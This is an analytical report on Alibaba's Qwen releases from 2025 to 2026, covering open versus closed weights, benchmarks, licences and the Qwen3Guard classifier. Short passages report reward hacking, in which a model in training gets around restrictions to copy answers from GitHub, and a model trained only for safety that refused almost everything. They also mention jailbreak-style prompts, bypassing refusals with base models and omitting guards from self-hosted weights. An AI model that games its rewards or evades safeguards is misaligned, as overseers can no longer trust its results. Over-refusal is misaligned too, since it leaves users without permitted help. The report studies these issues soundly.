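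Alibaba also published its strongest multimodal models. Qwen3-VL accepts images and video. The newsletter article *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)* says it outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 in Alibaba's tests of operating computers and phones. Qwen3-Omni adds audio input and spoken answers. Qwen3-Next was mainly an experiment in efficiency. It combines two kinds of attention layer and, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), activates a smaller share of its experts than other Qwen3 models do.

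The dated news list in Qwen's code repository includes eight models in April 2025, none in May or June, four in July and two by 8 August, when the list ends. That makes 14 in just over three months, not counting base versions and compressed copies. The list covers only the general text models, and adding Qwen3-Coder brings July to five, all within eleven days. Alibaba published at least three more models in September, and the eight sizes of Qwen3.5 in February and March 2026.

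The releases were only a few days apart, which makes a slow, separate review of each one less likely. The pace doesn't prove that Alibaba skipped safety tests, because it may have tested the models in parallel beforehand, and the 2507 models were updates of models already public.

### Qwen3Guard

Qwen3Guard is a safety classifier, a model that labels text as harmful or harmless. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, all under Apache 2.0. Qwen3Guard checks both user prompts and chatbot answers, and sorts harmful text into categories. "Violent" includes making weapons, and "non-violent illegal acts" includes hacking and drug production. Other categories include self-harm, personal data, copyright and "politically sensitive topics", which the report defines as false information about governments, history or public figures. Biological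 and chemical weapons have no category of their own.

Most earlier classifiers had two labels, safe and unsafe. Qwen3Guard adds "controversial", for content that some services would allow and others would block. To find such cases, the team trained two classifiers that differed in strictness, one on extra safe examples and the other on extra unsafe ones. They labeled a text controversial when the two classifiers disagreed. A company using Qwen3Guard can treat these cases as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode).

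There are two variants. The generative one reads a whole prompt or answer and writes out a verdict. The streaming one, according to *SalamahBench* (2026), judges the text again after every token. A chatbot that shows its answer word by word can therefore stop partway through a harmful answer.

The team measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier catches most harmful texts without raising many false alarms. The 8-billion-parameter generative version averaged 90.0 on seven English sets of user prompts, ahead of the best rival's 87.0. However, the team picked the better of the two modes separately for each set, and with either mode fixed, the average is about 86, slightly below that rival. On chatbot answers, the model leads even with the mode fixed, scoring 83.6 in strict mode against 79.9 for the best rival. The biggest difference was on the team's own Chinese test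 of political content, where Qwen3Guard scored 88.6 on prompts and 90.4 on answers in strict mode, and no rival reached 50 on either. Political content is a central concern of China's rules for public AI services.

*PGuard* (2026), a paper proposing a different kind of filter, classes Qwen3Guard as an external guardrail, a separate model that checks the question and the answer. The company running a chatbot writes software that sends each prompt to the guard, passes acceptable prompts to the chat model, and sends the answer back to the guard. That software also determines what happens after a warning. People who run the weights themselves can leave out the guard or ignore its labels, and the chat model works the same. On Alibaba's own servers, users can't access the filtering software.

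Qwen3Guard helps hosts block harmful requests, but it can't restrain someone who wants to make them. The team itself easily avoided refusals when it made some of its training data. Chat models with safety training rarely write harmful text, so the team had base models write the harmful examples it needed, including the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, which Alibaba had published in 2024.

### Safety training for a small Qwen3 model

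The report also tests Qwen3-4B, which had been public since April, on 2,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a dataset that includes requests disguised to get past a model's refusals. Two other models judged the answers. In direct mode, Qwen3-235B rated 47.5 percent of them safe, and WildGuard, a classifier from another group, rated 64.7 percent safe. In thinking mode, the figures fell to 43.8 and 59.0 percent. The two sets of ratings differ widely, but by either one, more than a third of the answers were unsafe in both modes.

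The team then trained the model further, using Qwen3Guard's verdicts as a reward. When safety was the only goal, both judges rated over 99 percent of the answers safe, but this was because the model refused almost everything. A second reward also counted helpfulness and penalised refusals. With it, the safe share in direct mode rose to 86.5 percent by one judge and 98.1 percent by the other, while the refusal rate fell from 12.9 to 5.3 percent. In thinking mode, the model's GPQA score dropped from 55.9 to 51.2.

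A fairly modest amount of extra training, on about 20,000 prompts, made Qwen3-4B much safer but somewhat worse at science. Alibaba hadn't done this before publishing the model, and the report describes the experiment only for that small model.

### Qwen3-Max

Alibaba previewed Qwen3-Max in September 2025, after what VentureBeat called a "busy summer" of open releases, and released the finished model on 23 September. *Qwen3-Max*, the Qwen team's post, describes a mixture-of-experts model with over a trillion parameters, pretrained on 36 trillion tokens. Customers could use it through Qwen Chat or the API. It scored 69.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and 74.8 on Tau2-Bench, a test of using tools in conversation with a customer. A thinking version, still in training, had scored 100 percent on two sets of competition maths problems, but it used a code interpreter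 and many parallel attempts.

The post covers training efficiency, benchmark scores and instructions for the API. It contains no safety tests and doesn't explain why the weights are private. The model's size alone wasn't unusual. Willison (2025), a programmer who tracks model releases on his blog, lists Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot had published on 11 July.

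Pricing fits the commercial account better. *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)* lists Qwen3-Max's international price as $1.20 per million input tokens and $6.00 per million output tokens. Alibaba charged $0.70 and $2.80 for Qwen3-VL, an open model. Any company with the hardware can host Qwen3-VL and undercut Alibaba, but only Alibaba can sell Qwen3-Max. The same article reports that Qwen3-Max scored slightly below the open Qwen3-235B on the version of the Intelligence Index used at the time, so Alibaba was charging more for a model that was no stronger, by this measure, than one it had released openly.

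### Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and its hosted sibling

Alibaba began the next generation with an open model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. It has about 70 percent more parameters than Qwen3-235B-A22B but uses fewer per token (17 billion instead of 22 billion). At 4 bits per weight, it takes up roughly 200 GB. According to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B* (2026), it was the first open-weight Qwen model with built-in image and video input, which Alibaba had previously kept in separate vision models. Qwen's model card lists support for 201 languages. The licence is again Apache 2.0.

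*Alibaba's latest flagship models are open-weights MoE performers*, another newsletter article, describes Qwen3.5-Plus as a hosted version of the same 397-billion-parameter model, with support for agent applications. Customers pay Alibaba for convenience and extra features, and anyone who doesn't want them can run the weights elsewhere.

This was a change for the Plus tier, because Alibaba had never offered Qwen2.5-Plus for download. The cheaper Flash tier also seems to have had an open counterpart, since *PGuard* treats Qwen3.5-Flash as another name for the open Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. By early 2026, Max was the only one of the three main hosted tiers without one.

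### The gap between the best open and closed models

Artificial Analysis scored the models of this period on one scale in early 2026, so the gap can be measured. The scale appears to have stayed the same between January and February, because Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 47 in both months. The September row below uses scores from April 2026 pages. The closed model's score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3 Max Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, and the open model's comes from Dataconomy's *Qwen3 235B A22B 2507 (Reasoning)*, which republishes Artificial Analysis data.

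| Date | Best open Qwen model | Best closed Qwen model | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507: 29.5 | Qwen3-Max: 31 | closed, by 1.5 |
| January 2026 | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507: 29 | Qwen3-Max-Thinking: 40 | closed, by 11 |
| February 2026 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B: 45 | Qwen3-Max-Thinking: 40 | open, by 5 |

The February row leaves out Qwen3.5-Plus because it runs the open model.

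The gap in September was too small to mean much, and it was reversed on the index used at the time. However, Qwen3-Max reached this level without reasoning first, while the open model's score is for its thinking version. Once Alibaba had trained its trillion-parameter model to reason, the closed tier pulled well ahead. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored 26 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, double its preview's score. For the first time since Qwen2.5-Max, a release threshold could plausibly explain why the weights were private.

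That lead lasted about three weeks, until Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scored five points above Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Alibaba published the new model's weights on the day of release. The threshold explanation works only if Alibaba's limit was below 40 in January and above 45 in mid-February, and Alibaba announced no safety finding in between. The index is a poor measure of danger, so Qwen3-Max-Thinking could still have been stronger in some area that worried the company, but Alibaba never named one.

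Competition is a simpler explanation for the change. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that scored 47, had already beaten Alibaba's best closed model in January. GLM-5, another open-weight model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 50 in February. Even with Qwen3.5, Alibaba was only third among open-weight developers, so publishing it added little general capability to what other companies had already released.

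## Closed flagships and smaller open models, March to June 2026

For about six weeks, Max was the only main hosted tier without an open counterpart. That ended on 2 April 2026, when Alibaba released Qwen3.6-Plus only as a hosted service. In the launch post, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-Plus*, the Qwen team promised to publish "smaller-scale variants" within days but didn't offer Plus's weights.

Alibaba released three closed models within three days, according to Jordamøn's (2026) newsletter article *The open-source runway*. They were Qwen3.6-Plus, an upgraded image generator, and Qwen3.5-Omni, which can hold spoken conversations. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that Alibaba had published the previous Omni model's weights but offered neither weights nor a licence for Qwen3.5-Omni. The team did publish the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) on 17 April.

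| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| around 1 April | Qwen3.5-Omni | closed | none |
| 2 April | Qwen3.6-Plus | closed | none |
| around 17 April | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | open | Apache 2.0 |
| 20 April | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | closed | none |
| 22 April | Qwen3.6-27B | open | Apache 2.0 |
| 20 May | Qwen3.7-Max | closed | none |

Alibaba introduced Qwen3.7-Max on Wednesday, 20 May 2026. CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.7-Max agent model to tackle complex AI workflows* (2026) appeared that day, and TechNode's *Alibaba introduces Qwen3.7-Max as next-gen AI agent model* (2026), published a day later, gives the day as Wednesday. Both reported that API access would follow soon.

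The cheapest hosted tier kept its open counterpart. Alibaba Cloud sells Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as Qwen3.6-Flash, and anyone can download the same model.

### Earlier closed flagships

Alibaba kept Qwen2.5-Turbo and Qwen2.5-Plus private in 2024 and Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025. Some coverage dated its move to closed models later than that. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, treated April 2026 as a break with a fully open past, writing in *Why China can't quit 'open' AI* that Alibaba had "released its third proprietary AI model, breaking with the open approach". Jordamøn dated the first major closed model to September 2025, when Qwen3-Max came out. The count in The Decoder's headline, *Alibaba launches Qwen3.6-Plus, its third proprietary AI model in days*, is correct because it covers only that week.

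Max stayed closed in April and May, as it always had been, but Plus and Omni, which both used to have open versions, no longer got them. The largest new open model had 35 billion parameters in April, down from 397 billion in February.

### What the small open models could do

Alibaba's own scores show how the two open models compared with the open flagship from February and with Qwen3.7-Max.

| Test | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B (open, February) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (open, April) | Qwen3.6-27B (open, April) | Qwen3.7-Max (closed, May) |
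|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 76.2 | 73.4 | 77.2 | 80.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder bugs) | 50.9 | 49.5 | 53.5 | 60.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 52.5 | 51.5 | 59.3 | 69.7 |
| SkillsBench (agent tasks) | 30.0 | 28.7 | 48.2 | 59.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | – | 86.0 | 87.8 | 92.4 |

The Terminal-Bench scores aren't strictly comparable. The team gave Qwen3.7-Max five hours per task and the other models three, but ran Qwen3.7-Max on a machine with fewer processors and less memory.

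Qwen3.6-27B beat the much larger February model on all four coding and agent tests in the table. Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen3.6-27B* that its published files take up 55.6 GB, against 807 GB for the older model, and he tried a compressed copy of 16.8 GB. Alibaba had stopped publishing large models, but its strongest published coding model could now fit on a good graphics card. Qwen3.6-27B's GPQA score is also higher than the 84.0 that Alibaba reported a year earlier for Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro.

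The text of Alibaba's announcements for the closed Qwen3.6 models mostly gives gains over earlier models. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-Max-Preview* reports that the preview scored 9.9 points higher than Qwen3.6-Plus on SkillsBench and 3.8 points higher on Terminal-Bench. The Decoder reported that Plus trailed Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 65.4 on Terminal-Bench. The preview must therefore have scored below 69.2, less than ten points ahead of the 27-billion-parameter model that Alibaba published two days later.

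The gap had widened by May. Qwen3.7-Max scored 56.6 on the Intelligence Index, according to the newsletter article *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. Build Fast with AI's *Qwen 3.7 Max Review* (2026) identifies the index version as v4.0. Doubleword's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B* lists that model at 43 on the same version, though a vendor's page is a weaker source. In February, the open Qwen3.5-397B-A17B had scored 45, five points above the best closed Qwen model then available. Qwen3.7-Max beat that open model's score by almost 12 points, though Qwen3.6-27B may have narrowed the gap a little.

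A release threshold could explain why Alibaba kept Qwen3.7-Max closed. It was the highest-ranked Chinese model on the index, so publishing its weights would have given the public a higher-ranked model than any other Chinese developer had released. On some tests the gain would have been small. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 80.6 on SWE-bench Verified and 67.9 on Terminal-Bench, both within two points of Qwen3.7-Max, and DeepSeek had published the weights of its earlier flagships.

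Alibaba claimed a larger lead on long tasks. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.7* describes a test in which the model had to speed up a kernel, a small program that does one heavy calculation on an AI chip. The chip was one of Alibaba's own, and the model had not seen it in training. The model worked for about 35 hours without human help, called tools 1,158 times, and produced code that ran ten times as fast as the reference version. Of three Chinese rivals, GLM-5.1 did best, with code 7.3 times as fast as the reference, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's was 3.3 times as fast. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* notes that no independent benchmark had confirmed the claim.

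A developer worried about misuse might well withhold models with that kind of endurance, since breaking into a network also takes many steps. But such a policy would not explain why Alibaba had also kept Qwen3.6-Plus closed, because that model reached only 1.1 times on the same test.

### The commercial case

Alibaba's executives said much more about money. On the March earnings call for the December quarter, chief executive Eddie Wu set a goal of more than $100 billion a year in combined cloud and AI revenue from outside customers within five years. According to the transcript, AllMind's *Q3 2026 Alibaba Group Holding Ltd Earnings Call*, he expected selling access to models through an API, or "model as a service", to become the cloud division's largest product. Token use on Alibaba's model platform had grown sixfold in three months.

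Alibaba reported its next results on 13 May. According to Futu's machine-made transcript of the call, *阿里巴巴2026財年Q4業績直播(即時傳譯)*, AI products brought in 9 billion yuan in the quarter, 30 percent of the cloud division's outside revenue. That implies total outside cloud revenue of about 30 billion yuan, or roughly $18 billion a year. To reach $100 billion in five years, this revenue would have to grow by about 40 percent a year, and it had just grown by 40 percent. Wu also expected annualised recurring revenue from models and applications to pass 10 billion yuan in the June quarter and 30 billion by the end of the year.

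The company needed the money, since it spent 17.3 billion yuan more than it took in that quarter, mainly because of its investment in AI. An executive told analysts that Alibaba had raised its per-token prices, that customers had accepted the increase, and that many were still waiting for access. He added that selling model access has higher margins than renting out raw computing power.

These figures can't show how much Alibaba earns from closed models. When an analyst asked, the executive answered that most of the model revenue came from the company's own models, including Qwen. His term, 自研, means "developed in-house", but the interpreter translated it as "proprietary", and KrASIA's *Has Alibaba's AI bets started to meet the revenue test?* also uses "proprietary". Revenue from in-house models includes what customers pay Alibaba to run open models such as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

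Wu never mentioned open weights in his prepared remarks on the two calls, so the link between the targets and the closed models is an inference, though a strong one. Other hosts can undercut Alibaba on its open models, and prices were already under pressure. KrASIA reported that DeepSeek was offering a temporary 75 percent discount on its V4 model. Customers could also reach Qwen3.7-Max through OpenRouter and Together AI, which offer many companies' models, according to Build Fast with AI. But because the weights were private, nobody could host it without Alibaba's agreement.

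Alibaba also cut back on free access. When it launched Qwen3.6-Plus, every user of Qwen Code, its command-line coding tool, could make 1,000 free calls a day. The Qwen Code instructions that the team posted with the two open models later that month don't include the offer. By the time Qwen3.7-Max came out, Alibaba was charging for access, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. The team describes the tool as open source, so the charge is presumably for the models it uses.

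In Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Unveils Qwen3.6-Plus to Accelerate Agentic AI Deployment for Enterprises* (2026), the company promised to keep supporting open source with "selected Qwen3.6 models in developer-friendly sizes". It didn't define the phrase, but three weeks later, in Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-27B*, the Qwen team introduced the 27-billion-parameter model as the size "the community has been asking for most". Alibaba's rough criterion for open models is what developers can conveniently run, and it set no limit on what the models can do. Qwen3.6-27B is ahead of a model almost fifteen times its size, so limiting size is a poor way to limit capability.

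Jordamøn also paraphrases Wu's explanation of why free models make business sense. Wu described local and cloud models as complementary, because developers who start with an open Qwen model at home need cloud computing when they build a real product. By January 2026 people had downloaded Qwen models more than a billion times from Hugging Face and made 113,000 variations of them, so there were many developers who might become cloud customers.

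Wu's argument explains why the small models are open better than it explains why the large ones are closed. A developer who outgrows a laptop needs a server whether the larger model is open or closed. But if the model is open, the developer can rent that server from one of Alibaba's competitors. The argument therefore accounts for the closed models only if Alibaba also wants to be sure of getting paid.

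### New leadership and a new business group

The Qwen team's leadership changed shortly before the closed releases. The Decoder described the Qwen3.5-Omni launch as coming amid "team upheaval", and Thorbecke mentioned in April that Alibaba had reshuffled its AI research team. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* says the closed models and the Qwen Code charges followed "turnover in the Qwen team's leadership" and interprets the sequence as a sign that Alibaba was now putting revenue ahead of reach.

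Only the order of events is documented. None of these accounts quotes a current or former manager linking the departures to the decision to withhold weights. The order does little to suggest a link for Max, because Qwen3-Max and Qwen3-Max-Thinking were closed before the upheaval. It suggests one more strongly for Plus and Omni, which both had open versions under the previous leadership. Alibaba still published small models under Apache 2.0 after the change, so the new managers hadn't given up on open weights.

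On the March call, Wu announced a reorganisation that put Alibaba's research lab, Tongyi Lab, into a new business group called Alibaba Token Hub. The group also includes the business that sells API access, the Qwen business unit and an enterprise agent platform called Wukong. Wu defined its mission as "creating, delivering, and applying tokens". Having the people who build the models in the same group as the people who sell them could naturally give sales more say in decisions about releasing weights, but Wu didn't say so.

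### Retreat or division by size

Observers disagreed about what Alibaba would do next. Jordamøn thought the company was withdrawing from open release after benefiting from it, and his best evidence was its video generator, WAN. Alibaba had published versions 2.1 and 2.2 under Apache 2.0, and people had downloaded them over 30 million times. Versions 2.5, 2.6 and 2.7 were available only as a service. More than 100 developers backed a request for the 2.5 weights, but Alibaba hadn't published them by April. If Alibaba treated its text models the same way, it would next stop publishing even the small ones.

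Thorbecke expected the mix of open and closed models to last. She argued that Chinese companies gain too much from open models to abandon them, since other people's improvements spread quickly and the government approves. In her view, Alibaba was closing its best models to escape a price war, which gives it no reason to withhold the small ones. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, an anonymous commenter in a thread about Qwen3.6-Plus made the same point more harshly, saying the small models had always been advertising.

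The releases of April and May support the view that Alibaba was mixing open and closed models more than the view that it was retreating from open release. Alibaba kept its promise to publish smaller Qwen3.6 models within three weeks, and they were better than their predecessors at the same sizes. There is still reason for doubt, because Alibaba had already closed WAN, a successful open line, without announcing a policy. Neither side of this debate foresaw that Alibaba would publish a Max model in August.

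### Whether anyone cited safety

Alibaba's launch posts for Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Qwen3.7-Max don't explain why the weights are private or mention any danger in publishing them. Wu didn't raise safety in his prepared remarks on either earnings call.

The Qwen team came closest to giving a safety reason for keeping the weights private in a passage of the Qwen3.7 post about reward hacking, in which a model in training earns its reward by cheating instead of doing the task. In software exercises, for example, a model might get around its restrictions and look up the correct answer on GitHub, where the original code is stored. The team used Qwen3.7-Max to search training records for such cases. Over more than 80 hours, it wrote 13 new detection rules and flagged 1,618 cases. This work is useful, and a model that learns to get around restrictions is a safety concern, but the team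 presented the monitoring as a way to keep rewards reliable and the model improving. It didn't connect the result with the decision to keep the weights private.

Of the closed models, Qwen3.5-Omni has the most obvious safety argument for staying closed. The Decoder reported that users can upload a recording of their own voice and have the assistant speak in it. Fraudsters could use this feature to imitate someone else. A company that runs the model on its own servers can at least check what people upload, though Alibaba didn't make this argument.

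Thorbecke raised the danger of open weights after Anthropic's new Mythos model had caused alarm about AI and hacking. She thought the fears were partly reflexive, because criminals would need enormous computing resources to run the largest models and because outsiders can inspect open ones for flaws. The first reason applies to models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more, which Alibaba had stopped publishing, but not to Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on one graphics card.

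## The published weights of Qwen3.8-Max, July to October 2026

Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 19 July 2026, days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. In a post that The Indian Express (2026) reproduced, the Qwen team said its model had 2.4 trillion parameters, ranked it "second only to Fable 5" (Anthropic's Claude Fable 5), and said it was "going open-weight soon". The team gave no benchmark scores to support the ranking.

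The team had also promised open Max weights "soon" in February 2025, and never delivered them. This time it published them 24 days later.

On the day of the preview, Alibaba's rival Moonshot announced that demand was straining its processors and that it was pausing new subscriptions. Alibaba, meanwhile, was trying to attract developers. It was offering the preview at ten percent of the standard price, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* (2026).

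| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 July | Alibaba previews Qwen3.8-Max and promises open weights |
| 27 July | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3 |
| around 2 August | Alibaba starts selling Qwen3.8-Max through its API |
| 12 August | Alibaba publishes the Max weights as Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
| 14 August | Alibaba publishes Qwen3.8-27B |
| 26 August | Alibaba publishes Qwen3.8-Flash |
| 2 September | Alibaba releases a newer hosted version of Qwen3.8-Max |

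The dates for the Max and 27B weights come from the news list in Qwen's code repository. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* dates the API to 2 August and says both sets of weights followed within a week, but the repository's dates are ten and twelve days after 2 August.

The same article describes the release as Alibaba's answer to Kimi K3, after a period in which Moonshot and Z.ai had traded the lead among open-weight models. The timing fits, and K3 may well have influenced Alibaba's decision to publish the model, but it can't have prompted Alibaba to build it, because a model this size takes months to train. The closest thing to a reason on Qwen's model card is a remark that the new generation follows "widespread community adoption" of Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6.

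### How Alibaba trained it for long tasks

Qwen3.8-Max uses the same basic design as Qwen3.5. Three of every four layers use Gated DeltaNet, a method that keeps a compact running summary of the text. The fourth uses standard attention, which takes more memory as the text grows. This mix reduces the computing resources needed to process very long records, which helps a model that is supposed to work for days.

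Most of what Alibaba has disclosed about the training concerns reinforcement learning in simulated workplaces. The team varied the length of the tasks (from a single job to several days' work), the workspace (from one file to nested folders) and the harness (the software that gives a model its tools). A single reward system graded the results by running code, judging text and images against written criteria, and sending other agents to inspect them. The Decoder reported that the model's average on more than ten benchmarks rose from 0.474 to 0.725 as the team added environments, with the best result at about 4,000 environments. Alibaba hasn't disclosed the training data.

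In the longest of Alibaba's demonstrations, the model spent 16 days building a command-line tool, turning users' requests into tasks, then writing and testing the code without human help. In another, the team gave it a research paper on choosing training data for reasoning models, but no code. Over about 125 hours, it wrote 7,600 lines of code, ran 33 training jobs and reproduced the paper's six main results. It then tried 18 ideas of its own and beat the paper's method by 2.7 points on AIME 2024. In May, Alibaba had advertised a run of about 35 hours by Qwen3.7-Max.

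Alibaba chose and reported these cases itself, so they probably show the model at its best. Even so, safety researchers watch closely for models that can improve on a published training method without help, because such models could speed up AI development.

### Scores at launch

Artificial Analysis tested the hosted model on 5 August, a week before the weights came out. The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* gives its Intelligence Index score as 56, compared with 46 for Qwen3.7-Max. On 6 August Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.1.1 of the index, which raised scores slightly through better grading. That probably explains why *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* gives the scores as 58 and 47. Qwen3.8-Max ranked fifth overall and second among open-weight models, behind Kimi K3 at 60 and just ahead of Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.8 at 57.

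Three tests of multi-step work made up half the weight of version 4.1 of the index, according to the breakdown Artificial Analysis (2026) published in June. Qwen3.8-Max did very well on two of them. It scored 51.3 percent on a test of handling bank customers' requests, the best result of any model. On GDPval-AA, which ranks models on professional tasks, it gained 468 points and came close to the top by taking 64 steps per task, compared with 14 for Qwen3.7-Max. A task on the index cost $1.13, about twice as much as before, even though Alibaba had cut its price per token.

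The model's factual knowledge barely improved. On Artificial Analysis's test of factual questions, accuracy stayed at about 31 percent, but the hallucination rate rose from 23 to 40 percent because the model guessed more often instead of declining to answer. In Alibaba's own results, its GPQA score went from 92.4 to 92.6, while its score on PaperBench, which tests whether a model can reproduce AI research papers, went from 64.8 to 93.0.

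Qwen3.8-Max was much better than Qwen3.7-Max at long tasks but only a little better at science. If that made it more dangerous, the added danger is more likely to be in hacking, which takes persistence with software, than in building weapons, which depends more on specialised knowledge. A model that guesses more often is also a worse source of that knowledge.

### What the download leaves out

| | Downloadable Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Hosted Qwen3.8-Max |
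|---|---|---|
| Input | text | text, images and video |
| Reasoning before answering | always on | users can turn it off |
| Context (text it can handle at once) | 262,144 tokens, extendable to 1.01 million | 1 million tokens by default |
| Alibaba's built-in tools | no | yes |

Leaving image input out of the Max download gives customers a reason to pay for the hosted version. That is a simpler explanation than caution about computer use, which a model that can read a screen is capable of. Alibaba published Qwen3.8-27B two days later with image and video input. On Qwen's card for that model, it scores 84.3 on OSWorld-Verified, a test of using a desktop computer, against 72.7 for Claude Opus 4.6. Alibaba therefore didn't consider computer use too dangerous to publish.

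### The Qwen3.8-Max licence

Most companies can use the Max weights commercially without asking Alibaba. Besides the attribution rule for very large products, the custom licence has a clause aimed at competitors. According to eWeek, a business that sells "model as a service" or an "AI work assistant" needs a separate licence once its aggregate revenue passes $50 million in any 12 consecutive months. Internal use is exempt, as are some single-purpose tools and tools unrelated to productivity.

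Alibaba's licence for Qwen3.8-Flash, written two weeks later, uses the same two terms and defines them. "Model as a Service" means giving others access to a model, for example through an API, with meaningful control over its inputs, settings or training data. An "AI Work Assistant" is a standalone product mainly for coding or office work, such as Alibaba's Qoder and QwenWork. The definition excludes shopping and map assistants, such as Alibaba's Taobao and AMap. If the definitions in the Max licence are similar, Alibaba restricted the model in the markets where it sells Qwen itself.

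The clause also closes the gap in Eddie Wu's commercial case for open models, because large cloud companies now need Alibaba's agreement before they can sell access to Qwen3.8-Max. eWeek describes the smaller 27-billion-parameter model as a free way to start using Qwen and the Max licence as a charge on customers who grow. It also reports Alibaba's claim of more than 3 billion downloads and 300,000 derivatives (models others have made from Qwen) across Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese download site.

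Forkast, a news site, was more critical, writing that Alibaba had abandoned Apache 2.0 for a restrictive licence. That is true of the largest open Qwen models, such as Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, but Alibaba had never licensed a Max model to the public on any terms, so the new licence made the Max tier much more open.

From a safety point of view, the revenue limit restricts the wrong companies. Large cloud companies need permission even though they tend to have the staff and systems to detect misuse, while a small host with no monitoring doesn't need it. The licence might still keep the number of hosts down, but Artificial Analysis lists four companies that sell access to the downloadable version.

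### Qwen3.8-27B passes the closed flagship

Alibaba published Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0. Unlike the Max download, it lets users turn reasoning off. The table combines figures from Qwen's model cards for the two open models, so some test settings may differ.

| Test | Qwen3.7-Max (closed, May) | Qwen3.8-27B (open, August) | Qwen3.8-Max (open, August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (fixing hard software bugs) | 60.6 | 61.7 | 67.7 |
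| DeepSWE 1.1 (coding agents) | 21.6 | 42.2 | 56.6 |
| NL2Repo-Bench (writing whole code projects) | 47.2 | 42.3 | 55.9 |
| CoWorkBench (long office tasks) | 64.6 | 70.7 | 74.8 |
| Agents' Last Exam (tasks passed) | 11.8 | 20.4 | 27.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 92.4 | 89.2 | 92.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) | 41.4 | 30.8 | 43.6 |

The small model beats the closed flagship from May on four of the five tests of practical work, and nearly doubles its score on DeepSWE. It scores well below the flagship on two science tests of expert questions, as small models tend to. It also beats the closed Qwen3.7-Plus on all eight coding and agent tests on the small model's card, but trails it on the same two science tests.

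CoWorkBench is one of Alibaba's in-house tests, and eWeek relayed a warning that no full like-for-like comparison existed at release. However, the independent index score supports the same conclusion. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, noted that the model was one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and an August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion. He called it "truly astonishing".

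### How long the Qwen3.7-Max level stayed closed

The index scores can be used to calculate how long Alibaba kept Qwen3.7-Max's level of capability out of public hands by keeping the model private. All four scores below date from between the launch of version 4.1.1 on 6 August and the launch of version 4.2 on 4 September, so they should be on the same scale. The last column counts from 20 May, when Alibaba introduced Qwen3.7-Max.

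| Model | Index score | Weights public | Days after Qwen3.7-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 47 | never | – |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 60 | 27 July | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | 12 August | 84 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52 | 14 August | 86 |

Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.7 Max* gives the release date as 19 May, which would add a day to each count.

The level of Alibaba's own closed model was therefore publicly available after twelve weeks, and two days later a model that runs on a good graphics card reached it too. Counting models from other developers, the delay was at most 68 days, because Kimi K3 had already passed that level. Artificial Analysis measured the score of 58 on the hosted version of Qwen3.8-Max. The downloadable version lacks image input, but this should make little difference because the index is mostly text-based, and a lead of 11 points leaves plenty of margin.

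The calculation uses the index's measure of general capability. Qwen3.8-27B still trailed Qwen3.7-Max on expert knowledge, so for difficult chemistry or biology, open-weight models reached Qwen3.7-Max's level only with Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, which require a server.

If Alibaba had kept Qwen3.7-Max private because it was too capable to publish, it must have changed its mind by August. One possible reason is that Kimi K3 was already public, so a slightly weaker model of similar size carried little marginal risk. That argument works fairly well for Qwen3.8-Max, although Alibaba promised the weights eight days before Moonshot published K3's. It works less well for Qwen3.8-27B, which brought strong coding ability to people who could never run K3. Alibaba hasn't made the argument for either model.

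### Qwen3.8-Flash and a newer hosted Max

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash on 26 August and published its weights the same day, as Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Releases Smaller, Cost-Effective Qwen AI Model* (2026) reported. The downloadable version is called Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Alibaba described it as competitive with Claude Opus 4.6 and said its architecture, designed for the next generation, Qwen4, greatly reduces the cost of training and running a model.

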